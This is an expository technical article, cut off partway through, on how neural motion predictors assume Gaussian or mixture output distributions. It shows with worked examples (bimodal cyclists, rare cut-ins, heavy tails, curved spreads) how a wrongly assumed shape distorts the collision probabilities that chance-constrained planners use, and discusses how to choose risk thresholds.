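# Assumed probability distributions in neural motion prediction and their risks for collision avoidance

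## How a neural network predicts a distribution and a planner uses it

Motion prediction estimates where the pedestrians, vehicles, robots, aircraft or ships around a machine will be over the next few seconds, so that the machine can plan a path that avoids them. How far ahead it must predict depends on the machine's task. *Pedestrian Behavior Prediction for Automated Driving* (Herman, Wagner and colleagues, 2020) puts the horizon for automatic emergency braking at one to two seconds, and says these systems typically predict motion with simple equations. A self-driving car in ordinary traffic must predict further ahead, and for that task neural networks trained on recorded movement now outperform the equations on most public datasets.

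An *agent* is anything whose motion the machine has to predict. An agent's past seldom determines its future. For example, a car that slows at a junction without changing its heading may still turn left or right. A *probabilistic predictor* therefore outputs a distribution over the agent's future positions instead of one path. *Deep Learning-based Vehicle Behaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Applications* (Mozaffari, Al-Jarrah and colleagues, 2019) defines the general problem as computing $P(X \mid O)$, the probability of the future states $X$ of the surrounding vehicles given the observations $O$. Computing this joint distribution is often intractable because vehicles react to one another, so many predictors handle one vehicle at a time.

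The designer usually chooses a formula for the distribution in advance, most often the Gaussian, or bell curve, and the network outputs the numbers that go into it. As a result, few networks can output a distribution of any shape.

### One forecast, step by step

*Social LSTM* (Alahi, Goel and colleagues, 2016) used a test set-up that *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell, 2026) still uses. The data give a pedestrian's position every 0.4 seconds. The network reads eight positions (3.2 seconds) and forecasts the next twelve (4.8 seconds). It outputs five numbers for each future step, sixty in all: two for the expected position, two for the spread (one per axis), and one for the correlation between the axes.

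Those numbers describe a *density*, which is the probability per square metre at each point on the ground. The density multiplied by a small area is roughly the chance that the pedestrian will be in that area. The *mean* $\mu$ is the average position. The *standard deviation* $\sigma$ measures the spread along one direction, and the *covariance* $\Sigma$ is a two-by-two matrix that contains the spread in both directions and the correlation between the two coordinates. A covariance can be drawn on the ground as an ellipse. A *mode* is a separate peak of the density, often corresponding to one possible decision, such as turning or going straight. The *tail* is the part of the density far from the centre, which covers the rare outcomes.

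In one dimension the Gaussian density is

$$p(y)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}}\exp\left(-\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

and in two dimensions

$$p(\mathbf{y})=\frac{1}{2\pi\sqrt{\det\Sigma}}\exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}d^2\right),\qquad d^2=(\mathbf{y}-\boldsymbol{\mu})^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\mathbf{y}-\boldsymbol{\mu}).$$

Here $\det\Sigma$ grows with the area of the ellipse. The Mahalanobis distance $d$ is the distance from the mean in standard deviations, so the same physical distance gives a smaller $d$ along the ellipse's long axis than along its short axis.

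For any two-dimensional Gaussian, the probability of landing more than $d$ standard deviations from the mean is $\exp(-d^2/2)$. That is 13.5% for two standard deviations, 1.1% for three and about four in a million for five. The five numbers from the network set the ellipse's position, size, shape and orientation, but they don't affect these percentages. The percentages are fixed by the choice of *parametric family*, a set of distributions that share one formula and differ only in a few numbers.

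### What the training loss rewards

Engineers train the network on recorded tracks, where they know what happened next. The usual loss is the *negative log-likelihood* (NLL), which is low when the predictor gave high density to the position that the agent actually reached. For the one-dimensional Gaussian it is

$$-\log p(y)=\tfrac{1}{2}\log 2\pi+\log\sigma+\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

and for the two-dimensional one

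$$-\log p(\mathbf{y})=\log 2\pi+\tfrac{1}{2}\log\det\Sigma+\tfrac{1}{2}d^2.$$

The first term is constant, so it has no effect on training. The second rewards a narrow forecast. The third rewards a mean close to the true value, but a large error adds little to the loss if the predicted spread is wide.

Suppose the one-dimensional forecast is off by half a metre. The loss is 11.1 with $\sigma=0.1$ m, 0.7 with $\sigma=0.5$ m, and 1.6 with $\sigma=2$ m. Overconfidence raises the loss far more than caution here. For a single forecast, the loss is lowest when $\sigma$ equals the size of the error. Over many similar scenes, the best $\sigma^2$ is the average squared error.

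Researchers disagree about how well this works in practice. *DD-MDN* (2026) concludes that a network trained this way needs no manual tuning of its covariance, because the NLL is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that its long-run average is lowest when the predicted distribution is the true one. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues object that the second and third terms pull the covariance in opposite directions, and that a network can drift towards one extreme and output regions far too small or too large. The NLL is strictly proper, but that property concerns the lowest possible loss over all distributions, whereas a real network has finite data, an imperfect optimiser and only one family to choose from.

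### From the forecast to a decision

The forecast then goes to the planner, the software that chooses the machine's own path. In a common design called *model predictive control*, the planner computes the best sequence of steering and speed commands for the next few seconds, carries out only the first, and starts again with fresh observations. *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty* (Cheng, Murray and Burdick, 2021) gives once a second as a typical replanning rate. At that rate, new observations correct a five-second forecast several times before its last step arrives, so accuracy matters somewhat less for the distant steps and more for the near ones.

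"Best" means cheapest by some measure of progress and comfort, subject to a limit on risk. The limit usually takes the form of a *chance constraint*,

$$P(\text{collision})\le\delta,$$

where the *risk threshold* $\delta$ is the largest probability of collision that the designer accepts. Designers do not set $\delta$ to zero, because a Gaussian density is above zero everywhere and no path would qualify. As *Tight Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) explains, chance constraints permit violations in unlikely scenarios and so restrict the vehicle's performance less.

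With a Gaussian the check can be a single line of arithmetic. Xu, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline*, take the gap between two vehicles at their predicted closest approach, call it $g$, and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of their relative position along the line between them. The collision probability is then

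$$P=1-\Phi(g/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. In their worked case at an intersection, the other car will most likely keep straight on (probability 0.79), and if it does, the computed collision probability is 0.42 against a threshold of 0.01. The software marks the strip of road that the other car would sweep as unsafe, and the planner stops short of it. A figure of 0.42 means a gap of only a fifth of a standard deviation; to get down to 0.01 the gap would have to be 2.3. Their forecasts come from a bank of filters with hand-written motion models rather than from a neural network, but the sum is the same for any Gaussian.

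Planners also run the calculation backwards, from $\delta$ to a distance. *Moving Obstacle Collision Avoidance via Chance-Constrained MPC with CBF* (2023) uses a standard lemma by which a linear chance constraint on a Gaussian becomes an ordinary margin of so many standard deviations:

| Risk threshold δ | Margin in standard deviations | Margin if σ = 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.33 | 1.2 m |
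| 0.001 | 3.09 | 1.5 m |
| 0.00000001 | 5.61 | 2.8 m |

The middle column comes entirely from the Gaussian formula, so filling in the last row doesn't require observing any pedestrians five standard deviations from the forecast.

The pedestrian planner of Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues instead multiplies the predicted density at the robot's position by the area of the disc in which robot and pedestrian would touch. It requires this product to stay at or below the threshold and solves for the smallest Mahalanobis distance that meets this requirement. It also enforces a minimum distance in metres from the predicted mean, regardless of the covariance. Like the check at closest approach, this method assesses risk at one moment at a time, not over a whole path.

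### Why designers fix the formula in advance

The practice of assuming a distribution predates self-driving cars. In *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression* (1994), Nix and Weigend took a network that predicted only a mean and added a second output for the variance $\sigma^2$, using an exponential to keep it positive. They trained both outputs with the NLL. They assumed a Gaussian because estimating the shape of a distribution without a formula takes a lot of data, while estimating its width takes much less. They added that any single-peaked family would work, though they worked out the method for the Gaussian.

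*Mixture Density Networks* (Bishop, 1994) addresses problems that have several right answers, such as finding the joint angles that bring a robot arm's hand to a given point. A network trained on squared error returns the average of the right answers, which may itself be wrong. Bishop instead had the network output a *Gaussian mixture*, a weighted sum of Gaussians, which can have several modes. Bishop and Qazaz later described Nix and Weigend's network as the special case with one component.

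*Social LSTM* brought the single Gaussian to pedestrian prediction. It gave each person an LSTM, a type of network that reads a sequence while keeping a running memory, and pooled the memories of people near one another. Following earlier work on generating handwriting, it assumed a two-dimensional Gaussian for each person's position at each step. Alahi and colleagues trained the network on the whole distribution but scored it only by distance from the true positions, so their published errors do not show whether the Gaussians had the right spread. *Recent Deep Learning in Crowd Behaviour Analysis* (2025) points out that the method also assumes steps and pedestrians are independent given their Gaussians, which turns the loss into a simple sum. According to *Vision-based Multi-future Trajectory Prediction* (2023), this kind of output then fell out of favour until around 2020, when a network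 called Social-STGCNN used it again.

The Gaussian has lasted because it is convenient at every stage. The last layer of the network is small, and the loss is an explicit formula that a computer can differentiate. If the machine's own position is also uncertain, the planner adds the two covariance matrices and still has a Gaussian. Speed matters most in the risk calculation, since a planner may compare many candidate paths in each cycle. Xu and colleagues' software completes a full cycle in 12.7 milliseconds. In *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026) note that exact collision probabilities are generally intractable, so they treat their robot as a square, over which the Gaussian integral has a closed form.

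### What recent predictors output

*Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting* (2026) calls the Gaussian mixture the de facto standard for road traffic. Each component represents one possible trajectory and has a weight. Developers often simplify the covariance to a circle of fixed size, so the network predicts the trajectories but not the spread around them.

Some leading predictors do not output a probability distribution. *Mode-as-Sequence* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which took first place in Waymo's 2025 interaction prediction challenge, outputs a handful of trajectories with confidence scores that need not add up to one. These scores are enough to rank the trajectories, but a planner that needs a collision probability has to turn them into weights and assume a spread around each path. Zhou and colleagues set out to solve the problem that every training scene contains just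 one real future, so the data never show directly which other futures were possible.

Some recent predictors still use explicit formulas. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking* (2026) takes several modern networks, keeps their methods of generating sample paths, and replaces the final position output with a mean, two standard deviations and a correlation, the same five numbers as in 2016. *AeroCast* (2026) predicts the motion of flying obstacles in three dimensions with five Gaussians at each of fifty steps, 1,750 numbers in all, and keeps every standard deviation at or above 5 centimetres, the noise level of the measuring system. *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (2026) also tries the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, and sums of five Gaussians that share a centre but differ in width. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty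 of Proposals?* (2025) surveys other predictors, which produce sample paths or sequences of discrete motion tokens without a fixed formula for the whole distribution.

Neural predictors can model complex paths without an explicit distributional form, as Shen, Ou and colleagues (2026) note in *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments*. But when a planner needs a probability, the network's last layer often reintroduces such a form.

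### Randomness, ignorance and the wrong shape

A forecast can be uncertain because people are unpredictable. Two pedestrians with the same past may do different things, and more data does not reduce this *aleatoric* uncertainty. A good distribution should show it. A forecast can also be uncertain because the network has seen too few similar scenes. This is *epistemic* uncertainty, and more data reduces it. Engineers estimate it by, for example, training several networks and comparing their predictions, but Cheng and colleagues observe that these methods, too, mostly output a Gaussian or a mixture of Gaussians.

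A *wrong shape*, or misspecification, is a separate fault in which no member of the chosen family matches the true distribution. Suppose a car will end up two metres to the left or two metres to the right of its present line, with equal probability. The Gaussian with the lowest average NLL has the same mean and covariance as the real behaviour, so it is centred on the present line with a standard deviation of about two metres, and its density is highest where the car will not be. More training data would make the estimates of the mean and width more precise but would not move the peak away from the present line. Mozaffari and colleagues give the example of a car that is closing on a slower one and may either brake or change lane, where the average of the two manoeuvres runs into the car ahead.

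Cheng and colleagues designed an experiment with German motorway data to isolate this fault. To rule out missing information as the cause, they trained the models only on recordings that matched the test cases to within two feet over the first two seconds, and they told the models which lane each driver was heading for. The Gaussian still mispredicted rare deviations badly, and they found that larger datasets would not improve the learned models enough.

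The predicted variance also does not separate noise in the data from the model's misfit. Nix and Weigend acknowledged this about their own method, because the network learns the variance from its errors, which combine both. In their test on laser measurements, they knew that the errors were not Gaussian. On new data, 88.0% of the errors fell within two predicted standard deviations, compared with 95.4% for a true Gaussian.

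## How a wrong shape changes the computed collision probability

Training selects a distribution from the assumed family even when none of them matches the real behaviour. The selected distribution can be described precisely, and anyone with a table of the normal distribution can use that description to calculate the error in the collision probability.

### What training converges to

Let $p$ be the true distribution of an agent's position in some situation, and $q$ the distribution that the network outputs. Over many recordings of that situation, the average NLL approaches

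$$E_p[-\log q(Y)] = E_p[-\log p(Y)] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q),\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\int p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\,dy.$$

The first term on the right depends only on the real behaviour, so training cannot change it. The second is the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how far $q$ is from $p$ and is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. Lowering the average NLL therefore means lowering the divergence. Training moves $q$ toward the member of the family with the smallest divergence from $p$, which is $p$ itself if the family contains it.

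Stanford University's lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) derive this in a few lines from the law of large numbers. White (1982) had already given a rigorous version in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*. Building on work by Huber and Berk, White showed that the estimate still converges to a well-defined limit when the assumed family is wrong, but that this limit may not be correct for the quantity of interest. With a Gaussian, the limit is correct for the mean and covariance but generally incorrect for the probability of a collision.

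A short calculation shows why. Call the true mean $m$ and the true variance $v$. The average squared distance from the predicted mean $\mu$ is $v+(m-\mu)^2$, so the average loss in one dimension is

$$\tfrac12\log 2\pi+\log\sigma+\frac{v+(m-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

For any $\sigma$, the loss is smallest at $\mu=m$. Substituting this leaves $\log\sigma+v/(2\sigma^2)$, whose derivative $1/\sigma-v/\sigma^3$ is zero at $\sigma^2=v$. The loss depends on the true distribution only through $m$ and $v$, so two kinds of behaviour with the same mean and variance lead to the same forecast, even if one has a single peak and the other has five.

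*Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2018) proves the same result in any number of dimensions, with the covariance matrix in place of the variance, and shows that only one Gaussian reaches the minimum. A neural network outputs a different Gaussian for every scene. According to *The Degeneracy Distillery* (2026), the match still holds for each input, provided that the network can represent the true means and covariances and the training data cover the inputs. The examples below assume these conditions, unlimited data and a perfect optimiser, so any error in them comes only from the assumed shape.

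### Example A: a cyclist who may pass on either side

A cyclist is riding towards an obstacle with a delivery robot on its far side. The cyclist is equally likely to pass 2 m to the left or 2 m to the right of the obstacle's centre, and will stray from that line with a standard deviation of 0.3 m. The robot can stop directly behind the obstacle, at 0 m, or to one side, at +2 m. A collision means the cyclist comes within 0.5 m of the robot's position, measured sideways.

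The true mean is 0. The true variance is the variance around each line plus the squared distance from each line to the centre, $0.3^2+2^2=4.09$, so the fitted Gaussian has a standard deviation of 2.02 m.

For the robot at 0 m, the Gaussian gives

$$\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{0.5}{2.02}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{-0.5}{2.02}\right)=0.195.$$

In reality the cyclist would have to stray 1.5 m, or five standard deviations, from the chosen line. The probability of this is $2.9\times10^{-7}$ on either side.

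For the robot at +2 m, the Gaussian gives

$$\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{2.5}{2.02}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{1.5}{2.02}\right)=0.892-0.771=0.121.$$

The true probability is 0.452, which is the 0.5 chance that the cyclist comes this way times the 0.904 chance that the cyclist then stays within 1.67 standard deviations (0.5/0.3) of the line.

| Robot's position | Computed collision probability | True collision probability |
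|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 19.5% | about 3 in 10 million |
| +2 m | 12.1% | 45.2% |

The Gaussian gets the probabilities wrong and also ranks the two positions in the wrong order, so a planner that compares them picks +2 m, where the true risk is more than a million times higher.

A planner with a fixed risk threshold of δ = 1% fails differently, by rejecting both positions. Under the Gaussian, it has to move about 5 m from the centre to meet the threshold, but the true risk meets it everywhere within 0.88 m of the centre. In a narrow street, this robot would find no acceptable place to stop, although it could safely stop straight behind the obstacle.

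The figure of 19.5% is also the highest computed risk the Gaussian can give for any position, because its density is highest at its mean. An alarm set at 20% would therefore never go off, even where the true risk is 45%.

Satellite operators know this effect as *probability dilution*. Their uncertainty comes from imprecise tracking rather than a wrong shape, but the arithmetic is the same. *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) describes the paradox that noisier measurements lead to a lower computed collision probability, which an analyst can mistake for safety. *Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem* (2017) puts typical position uncertainties in the hundreds of metres and notes that the computed probability must then be small even when two satellites are on a collision course. For example, with a standard deviation of 200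 m in each direction and a combined radius of 10 m, a two-dimensional Gaussian gives a collision probability of at most $1-\exp(-\tfrac12(10/200)^2)$, or about 0.12%.

The same ceiling exists in risk formulas used on the ground. *Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation for Pedestrian Navigation* (2025) computes the risk to a pedestrian from the integral of the product of two one-dimensional Gaussians, one for the pedestrian and one for the other object. The integral is largest when both have the same centre, where it equals $1/\sqrt{2\pi(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)}$, and this maximum shrinks as either spread grows. A predictor that widens its Gaussian to cover two manoeuvres therefore lowers the highest risk that such a formula can give.

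### Example B: a car that rarely cuts in

A car in the next lane has a 99% chance of staying there and a 1% chance of cutting in. If it cuts in, it moves 3.5 m sideways on average. In both cases, its sideways position has a standard deviation of 0.3 m. A collision occurs if the car moves more than 3 m sideways.

The true distribution has a mean of $0.01\times3.5=0.035$ m and a variance of $0.3^2+0.01\times0.99\times3.5^2=0.2113$ m$^2$, so the fitted Gaussian has a standard deviation of 0.46 m. A shift of 3 m is $(3-0.035)/0.4596=6.45$ standard deviations above the mean, and the Gaussian assigns a probability of $5.6\times10^{-11}$ to a shift of 3 m or more.

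Almost all of the true probability comes from the cut-ins. A car that cuts in has a 95.2% chance of ending up beyond 3 m, since it would have to fall short by more than 1.67 standard deviations to stay within that distance. Cut-ins have a probability of 0.01, so they contribute $0.01\times0.952$, or about 0.95%. A car that stays in its lane would have to deviate by ten standard deviations to get that far, so it adds almost nothing. The Gaussian understates the risk by a factor of about 170 million.

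Close to the lane, the same forecast overestimates the probability of a shift. It gives a 3.0% chance of a shift above 0.9 m, compared with a true 1.1%, because the rare cut-ins raise the standard deviation from 0.3 m to 0.46 m. The wider distribution makes the planner too cautious about ordinary wobble but is still far too narrow to cover the cut-ins.

The error remains when the planner converts the risk threshold into a margin. For δ = 0.001, the margin is 3.09 standard deviations, which covers shifts of up to 1.46 m. The real chance of a larger shift is 1%, ten times the threshold.

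The loss is a poor indicator of errors in the collision probability. The fitted Gaussian has a KL divergence from the true distribution of 1.22 in example A and only 0.37 in example B, although the worst underestimate in A is by a factor of four. *Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* includes a lemma implying that the probabilities of any event under the two distributions differ by at most the square root of the divergence. For B that limit is 0.61, which is too loose to be useful for an event with a probability of 1%. The bound is least informative for rare events because it limits the difference between the two probabilities, not their ratio.

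If the cut-in happens only once in 10,000 times, the divergence drops to 0.006, so even a perfect model would improve the average loss by only that amount. But the computed collision probability is then about $1.5\times10^{-23}$, while the true one is about 1 in 10,000.

### Why more data does not help

White's result implies that a larger training set only brings the estimate closer to the best-fitting Gaussian. In example A, 10,000 recordings give the mean to about 2 cm and the standard deviation to about 3 mm. A million recordings reduce both errors tenfold, but the computed risks remain 19.5% and 12.1%.

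In Example B, more data does change the answer at first. A set of 100 recordings has a 37% chance of containing no cut-in, and the fitted standard deviation is then near 0.3 m. As cut-ins appear in the data, the standard deviation rises to 0.46 m, and the computed risk rises with it until it levels off at 6 in 100 billion.

Beyond 3 m, the Gaussian's estimate contradicts the training set. Ten thousand recordings contain about a hundred cut-ins, of which about 95 went beyond 3 m, so counting them would give an estimate close to 1%. The Gaussian cannot represent this because it keeps only a mean and a variance. Cheng and colleagues' motorway experiment also suggests this.

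The usual scores can also fail to reveal a wrong shape. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues report that researchers often choose a predictor only by the distance between its forecast and the true path, and that most leading Gaussian predictors come without any check of their stated confidence levels. In both examples the predicted mean and variance are exactly right, so checking them would not reveal the wrong shape either.

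### Missing modes

In both examples, the true distribution has two modes but the assumed family allows only one. This misfit makes the computed collision probability too low at the places where the agent may actually go and too high in between, where the agent will hardly ever be. When one mode is rare, as in example B, the fitted peak stays close to the common one, and the main effect is to underestimate the probability of a collision during the rare manoeuvre.

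Borca-Tasciuc, Sharma and Djeumou (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Classes*, demonstrated this effect with a simulated vehicle near an obstacle. The road ahead was either concrete with good grip or black ice, so the probability distribution for friction had two modes. They drew friction values from this distribution and from a Gaussian with the same mean and variance, then ran each value through a nonlinear model of the vehicle with the same starting state and fixed commands. More than 40% of the runs from the two-mode distribution ended in a collision, compared with fewer than 1% from the Gaussian. The uncertainty concerned the vehicle's own grip rather than another road user, and the vehicle could not react during a run. But the comparison isolates the effect of the distribution's shape well, since everything else was the same.

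Because the KL divergence is not symmetric, minimising $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$ instead of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$ can avoid the averaging by fitting a single peak. *Variational f-divergence Minimization* (2019) explains that if the peaks are far enough apart, a Gaussian fitted this way takes the mean and variance of one of them. *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) illustrates this with a two-peaked target, where the reversed fit has a separate solution near each peak.

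For collision avoidance, the reversed fit is hardly better than the fit it replaces. In example A, it might settle on the line at +2 m with a standard deviation of 0.3 m. It would then give a 90% risk at +2 m, twice the true value, and a risk of around $10^{-31}$ at −2 m, where the cyclist passes half the time. Recorded tracks are also poorly suited to this kind of training, because computing the reversed divergence requires the true density and the tracks provide only samples from it.

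Some predictors produce much the same result by design. Mozaffari and colleagues describe networks that first estimate the most probable manoeuvre and then forecast the path for that manoeuvre alone. These networks are unlikely to average a left turn with a right turn, but in example B such a network would always predict lane keeping and omit the cut-in from its forecast.

Sharma and Singh (2024), in *MMD-OPT*, consider Gaussian chance constraints unsuitable for predictors with several modes and plan from sampled paths instead. Their tests suggest that two modes make the risk harder to estimate even when the samples come from the right distribution. They compared their own risk measure with two common ones in 100 random layouts, each with three obstacles in uncertain positions. With Gaussian noise and five samples per obstacle, their measure led to half the worst-case collision rate that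 counting sampled collisions did. With two-mode noise, its worst-case rate was about a fifth of the rate for either alternative. A handful of samples can easily miss a rare mode. In example B, five samples contain no cut-in 95% of the time.

### Wrong tails

A distribution can have a single peak in the right place but heavier tails than a Gaussian, so large deviations are more common than the Gaussian formula predicts. A mixture of easy and difficult scenes is enough to produce heavy tails.

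*Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) examined the errors of two predictors, GRIP++ and FQA, on three sets of driving data. In every case the errors formed two groups, one of smaller errors and one of larger errors. The larger errors made up between 5.9% of the total (GRIP++ on the American NGSIM recordings) and 42.3% (FQA on ApolloScape). Each error is the average distance between the forecast and actual paths, analysed on a logarithmic scale, so the presence of two groups does not mean that the road users had two possible manoeuvres. It also does not prove that a Gaussian predictor would fail, because a network can output a larger standard deviation for scenes it recognises as difficult, though it cannot do this for difficult scenes that it cannot tell from easy ones.

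Suppose an agent's sideways deviation has a standard deviation of 0.3 m in 94% of such scenes and 1.5 m in the other 6%. The overall variance is $0.94\times0.3^2+0.06\times1.5^2=0.2196$, so the fitted Gaussian has a standard deviation of 0.47 m. Under this Gaussian, the probability of a deviation of more than 2.5 m to one side is about 5 in 100 million. The true probability is 0.29%, about 60,000 times higher.

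Nearer the centre, the Gaussian instead overestimates the probability of a deviation. It gives 14.3% for a deviation of more than 0.5 m to one side, when the true probability is 6.7%. A distribution whose tails are too light therefore underestimates the danger far from the forecast and overestimates it at moderate distances. A robot that relies on this forecast may swerve for pedestrians who pose no threat and fail to react to a dangerous but unusual movement.

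### Positions that physics or the road forbids

A Gaussian density is above zero everywhere, so it gives some probability to the far side of a wall and to places the agent could not reach in time. In *Non-Gaussian Chance-Constrained Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Vehicles under Agent Uncertainty*, Wang, Jasour and Williams (2020) call this unrealistic because physical laws limit where an agent can be.

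Suppose a cyclist is equally likely to be anywhere across a 3 m wide lane with a wall on each side. The standard deviation of the cyclist's position is $3/\sqrt{12}=0.87$ m, and the fitted Gaussian puts 8.3% of its probability beyond the walls. If a machine outside one wall could be hit only by a cyclist more than 2 m from the lane's centre towards it, the Gaussian gives a collision probability of 1.0%, while the true probability is zero.

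This misfit mostly overstates the collision risk, but it can also understate it. The probability that the Gaussian places beyond the walls is missing from the space between them. The cyclist is in the half-metre strip along one of the walls 16.7% of the time, but the Gaussian gives 8.2%, so a robot that stops in that strip faces about twice the computed risk.

Wang and colleagues tested how assigning probability to impossible positions affects a planner. They compared Gaussian mixture forecasts with mixtures of Gaussians cut off at two standard deviations, keeping the overall mean and covariance the same. The task was a U-turn near other traffic, in 100 variations and at ten risk levels. With the cut-off forecasts, the planner found a solution more often and its paths scored better on its objective. The results differed because the planner's risk bound used moments up to the fourth order,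 which are sensitive to the tails. A bound that used only the mean and covariance would have been identical for both kinds of forecast.

A cut-off is also risky, because it assigns zero probability to everything outside it. Limits based on speed and acceleration are dependable if the designer knows the agent's capabilities. Limits based on the road are less dependable, because cyclists sometimes ride onto pavements and cars sometimes cross solid lines. If the forecast rules out these movements, the computed collision probability omits any collisions they could cause.

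### Curved and skewed spreads

Even if a driver's actions followed a Gaussian distribution, the resulting positions usually would not. Wang and colleagues note that nonlinear equations of motion turn almost any distribution of actions into a non-Gaussian distribution of positions, and steering and braking are both nonlinear.

If a drone flies exactly 30 m in a straight line and its heading has a standard deviation of 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees), its possible final positions form an arc. The Gaussian with the same mean and covariance is an ellipse centred 28.7 m ahead, with standard deviations of 1.8 m forward and 8.6 m sideways. The centre of the ellipse is 1.3 m short of the arc, where the drone cannot end up.

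Here, a collision means that the drone ends its flight within 1 m of a given point. For a point on the arc two standard deviations from the mean heading, the true collision probability is 1.2%, but the Gaussian gives about 0.05%. For a point straight ahead at 27 m, the Gaussian gives 2.1%, but the true probability is zero because the drone always ends 30 m from its start. When the true spread is curved, a Gaussian therefore underestimates the collision probability near the ends of the arc and overestimates it on the inside of the curve.

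Uncertainty about how hard a car will brake produces a skewed spread of stopping distances. A car at 15 m/s that decelerates at 6 m/s² stops in 18.8 m. If the deceleration is 2 m/s² higher, the car stops 4.7 m sooner, and if it is 2 m/s² lower, the car needs another 9.4 m. A Gaussian is symmetric, so it cannot match both sides of this spread. It underestimates the probability of long stops, which are the ones that matter to a pedestrian further down the road, and overestimates the probability of unusually short ones.

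The distortion grows with the distance travelled. If the drone flies 3 m instead of 30 m, the centre of the ellipse is only 13 cm short of the arc, which is less than the width of most drones. *Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation through Gauss-Legendre Cubature and Non-Homogeneous Poisson Processes* (2025) also predicts that vehicle dynamics will produce non-Gaussian positions at long horizons. Its tests extend to six seconds, but they use spreads fitted to a Gaussian that widens from 10 cm to 1 m, so they do not measure how much a curved spread would change the risk.

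## Deciding how rare an event the prediction must get right

The harm caused by assuming the wrong shape for the distribution depends on the risk threshold δ. At δ = 5%, the planner relies on a part of the distribution that ordinary recordings cover well, but at δ = 10⁻⁸ it relies on movements that the recordings almost certainly do not contain.

### From a tolerable crash rate to δ

The threshold applies to one planning horizon, and a car drives through many of them. If 10-second horizons follow one another without overlap and the risk in each is exactly δ, the average time between violations is 10/δ seconds.

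| δ per 10-second horizon | Average time between violations, one car | Violations per day, 1,000 cars driving 10 hours each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.3 minutes | 180,000 |
| 0.001 | 2.8 hours | 3,600 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 278 hours | 36 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 27,800 hours | one every 3 days |
| 10⁻⁸ | 278,000 hours | one every 4 weeks |

Cheng and colleagues estimate that human drivers achieve a δ below 10⁻⁷, and they argue that machines moving among people need 10⁻⁸ or less. Crash statistics give a rough check. Waymo reports that in the areas where it runs driverless taxis, human-driven cars have 3.77 crashes with a reported injury and 0.21 with a serious injury or death per million miles. In a 10-second horizon, a car averaging 30 mph covers a twelfth of a mile, so these rates correspond to about 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 2 × 10⁻⁸ per horizon. The designer therefore has to decide which harm δ should limit before choosing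 a number.

A violation also need not cause harm. δ may limit the probability that another car leaves its predicted region, but the car can leave on a side where nobody is. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how ISO 21448, a safety standard for driver assistance and automated driving, allows for this. The engineer divides the tolerable rate of harm by the probability that a hazardous event leads to harm, which gives the tolerable rate of hazardous events. The probability of harm is the product of three probabilities: that someone is exposed, that nobody can then control the situation, and that the outcome is severe enough to count.

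Suppose someone is in the way in one violation out of ten, braking fails to resolve half of those cases, and one in five of the resulting crashes is serious. Then one violation in a hundred causes serious harm, so δ can be a hundred times the tolerable probability of serious harm. But each of the three figures needs its own evidence, and Betschinske and colleagues warn that these figures can depend on the system itself, because an automated car influences which situations it gets into.

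*System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline* (2024) uses a more formal method to derive a module's requirement, including a limit on its uncertainty, from the requirement on the whole system. The method relies on *assume-guarantee contracts*, which state what a module may assume about its inputs and what it must then guarantee about its outputs.

A single δ can also hide large differences between situations. *CUBICS* (2026) distinguishes conditional guarantees, one for each situation, from a marginal guarantee that averages them, weighted by how often each situation occurs. Suppose a car spends 99% of its time on open road with a risk of 10⁻⁹ per horizon and 1% near school crossings with a risk of 10⁻⁶. Its average risk is 1.1 × 10⁻⁸, close to the target of 10⁻⁸, although the risk near schools is a hundred times that target.

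Research planners use far larger values. The lowest thresholds that Cheng and colleagues found in earlier work were 0.001 for Gaussian models and 0.05 for Bayesian neural networks. *Chance-Constrained Trajectory Planning with Multimodal Environmental Uncertainty* (2025) plans around forecasts from the neural network Trajectron++ and sets its bound at 0.05 over a four-second horizon. A car that had violations at this rate would have one every 80 seconds on average. The planners stayed below the bound in the tests, and 0.05 is adequate for comparing algorithms, but success at 0.05 is no evidence that the same forecast is usable at 10⁻⁸.

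### Where the Gaussian stopped working on the motorway

In their motorway experiment, Cheng and colleagues measured how small δ can be before a fitted distribution becomes unreliable. They used highD, a dataset of drone recordings of German motorways, and cut the recordings into ten-second trajectories. The task was to predict the last eight seconds of each trajectory from the first two seconds and the positions and speeds of the surrounding cars.

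The researchers fitted a Gaussian to trajectories from matched scenes with a known target lane. They then drew the region that should contain all but a share δ of the trajectories and counted how many test trajectories left it. They included only departures within two seconds, because a real planner would have replanned by then.

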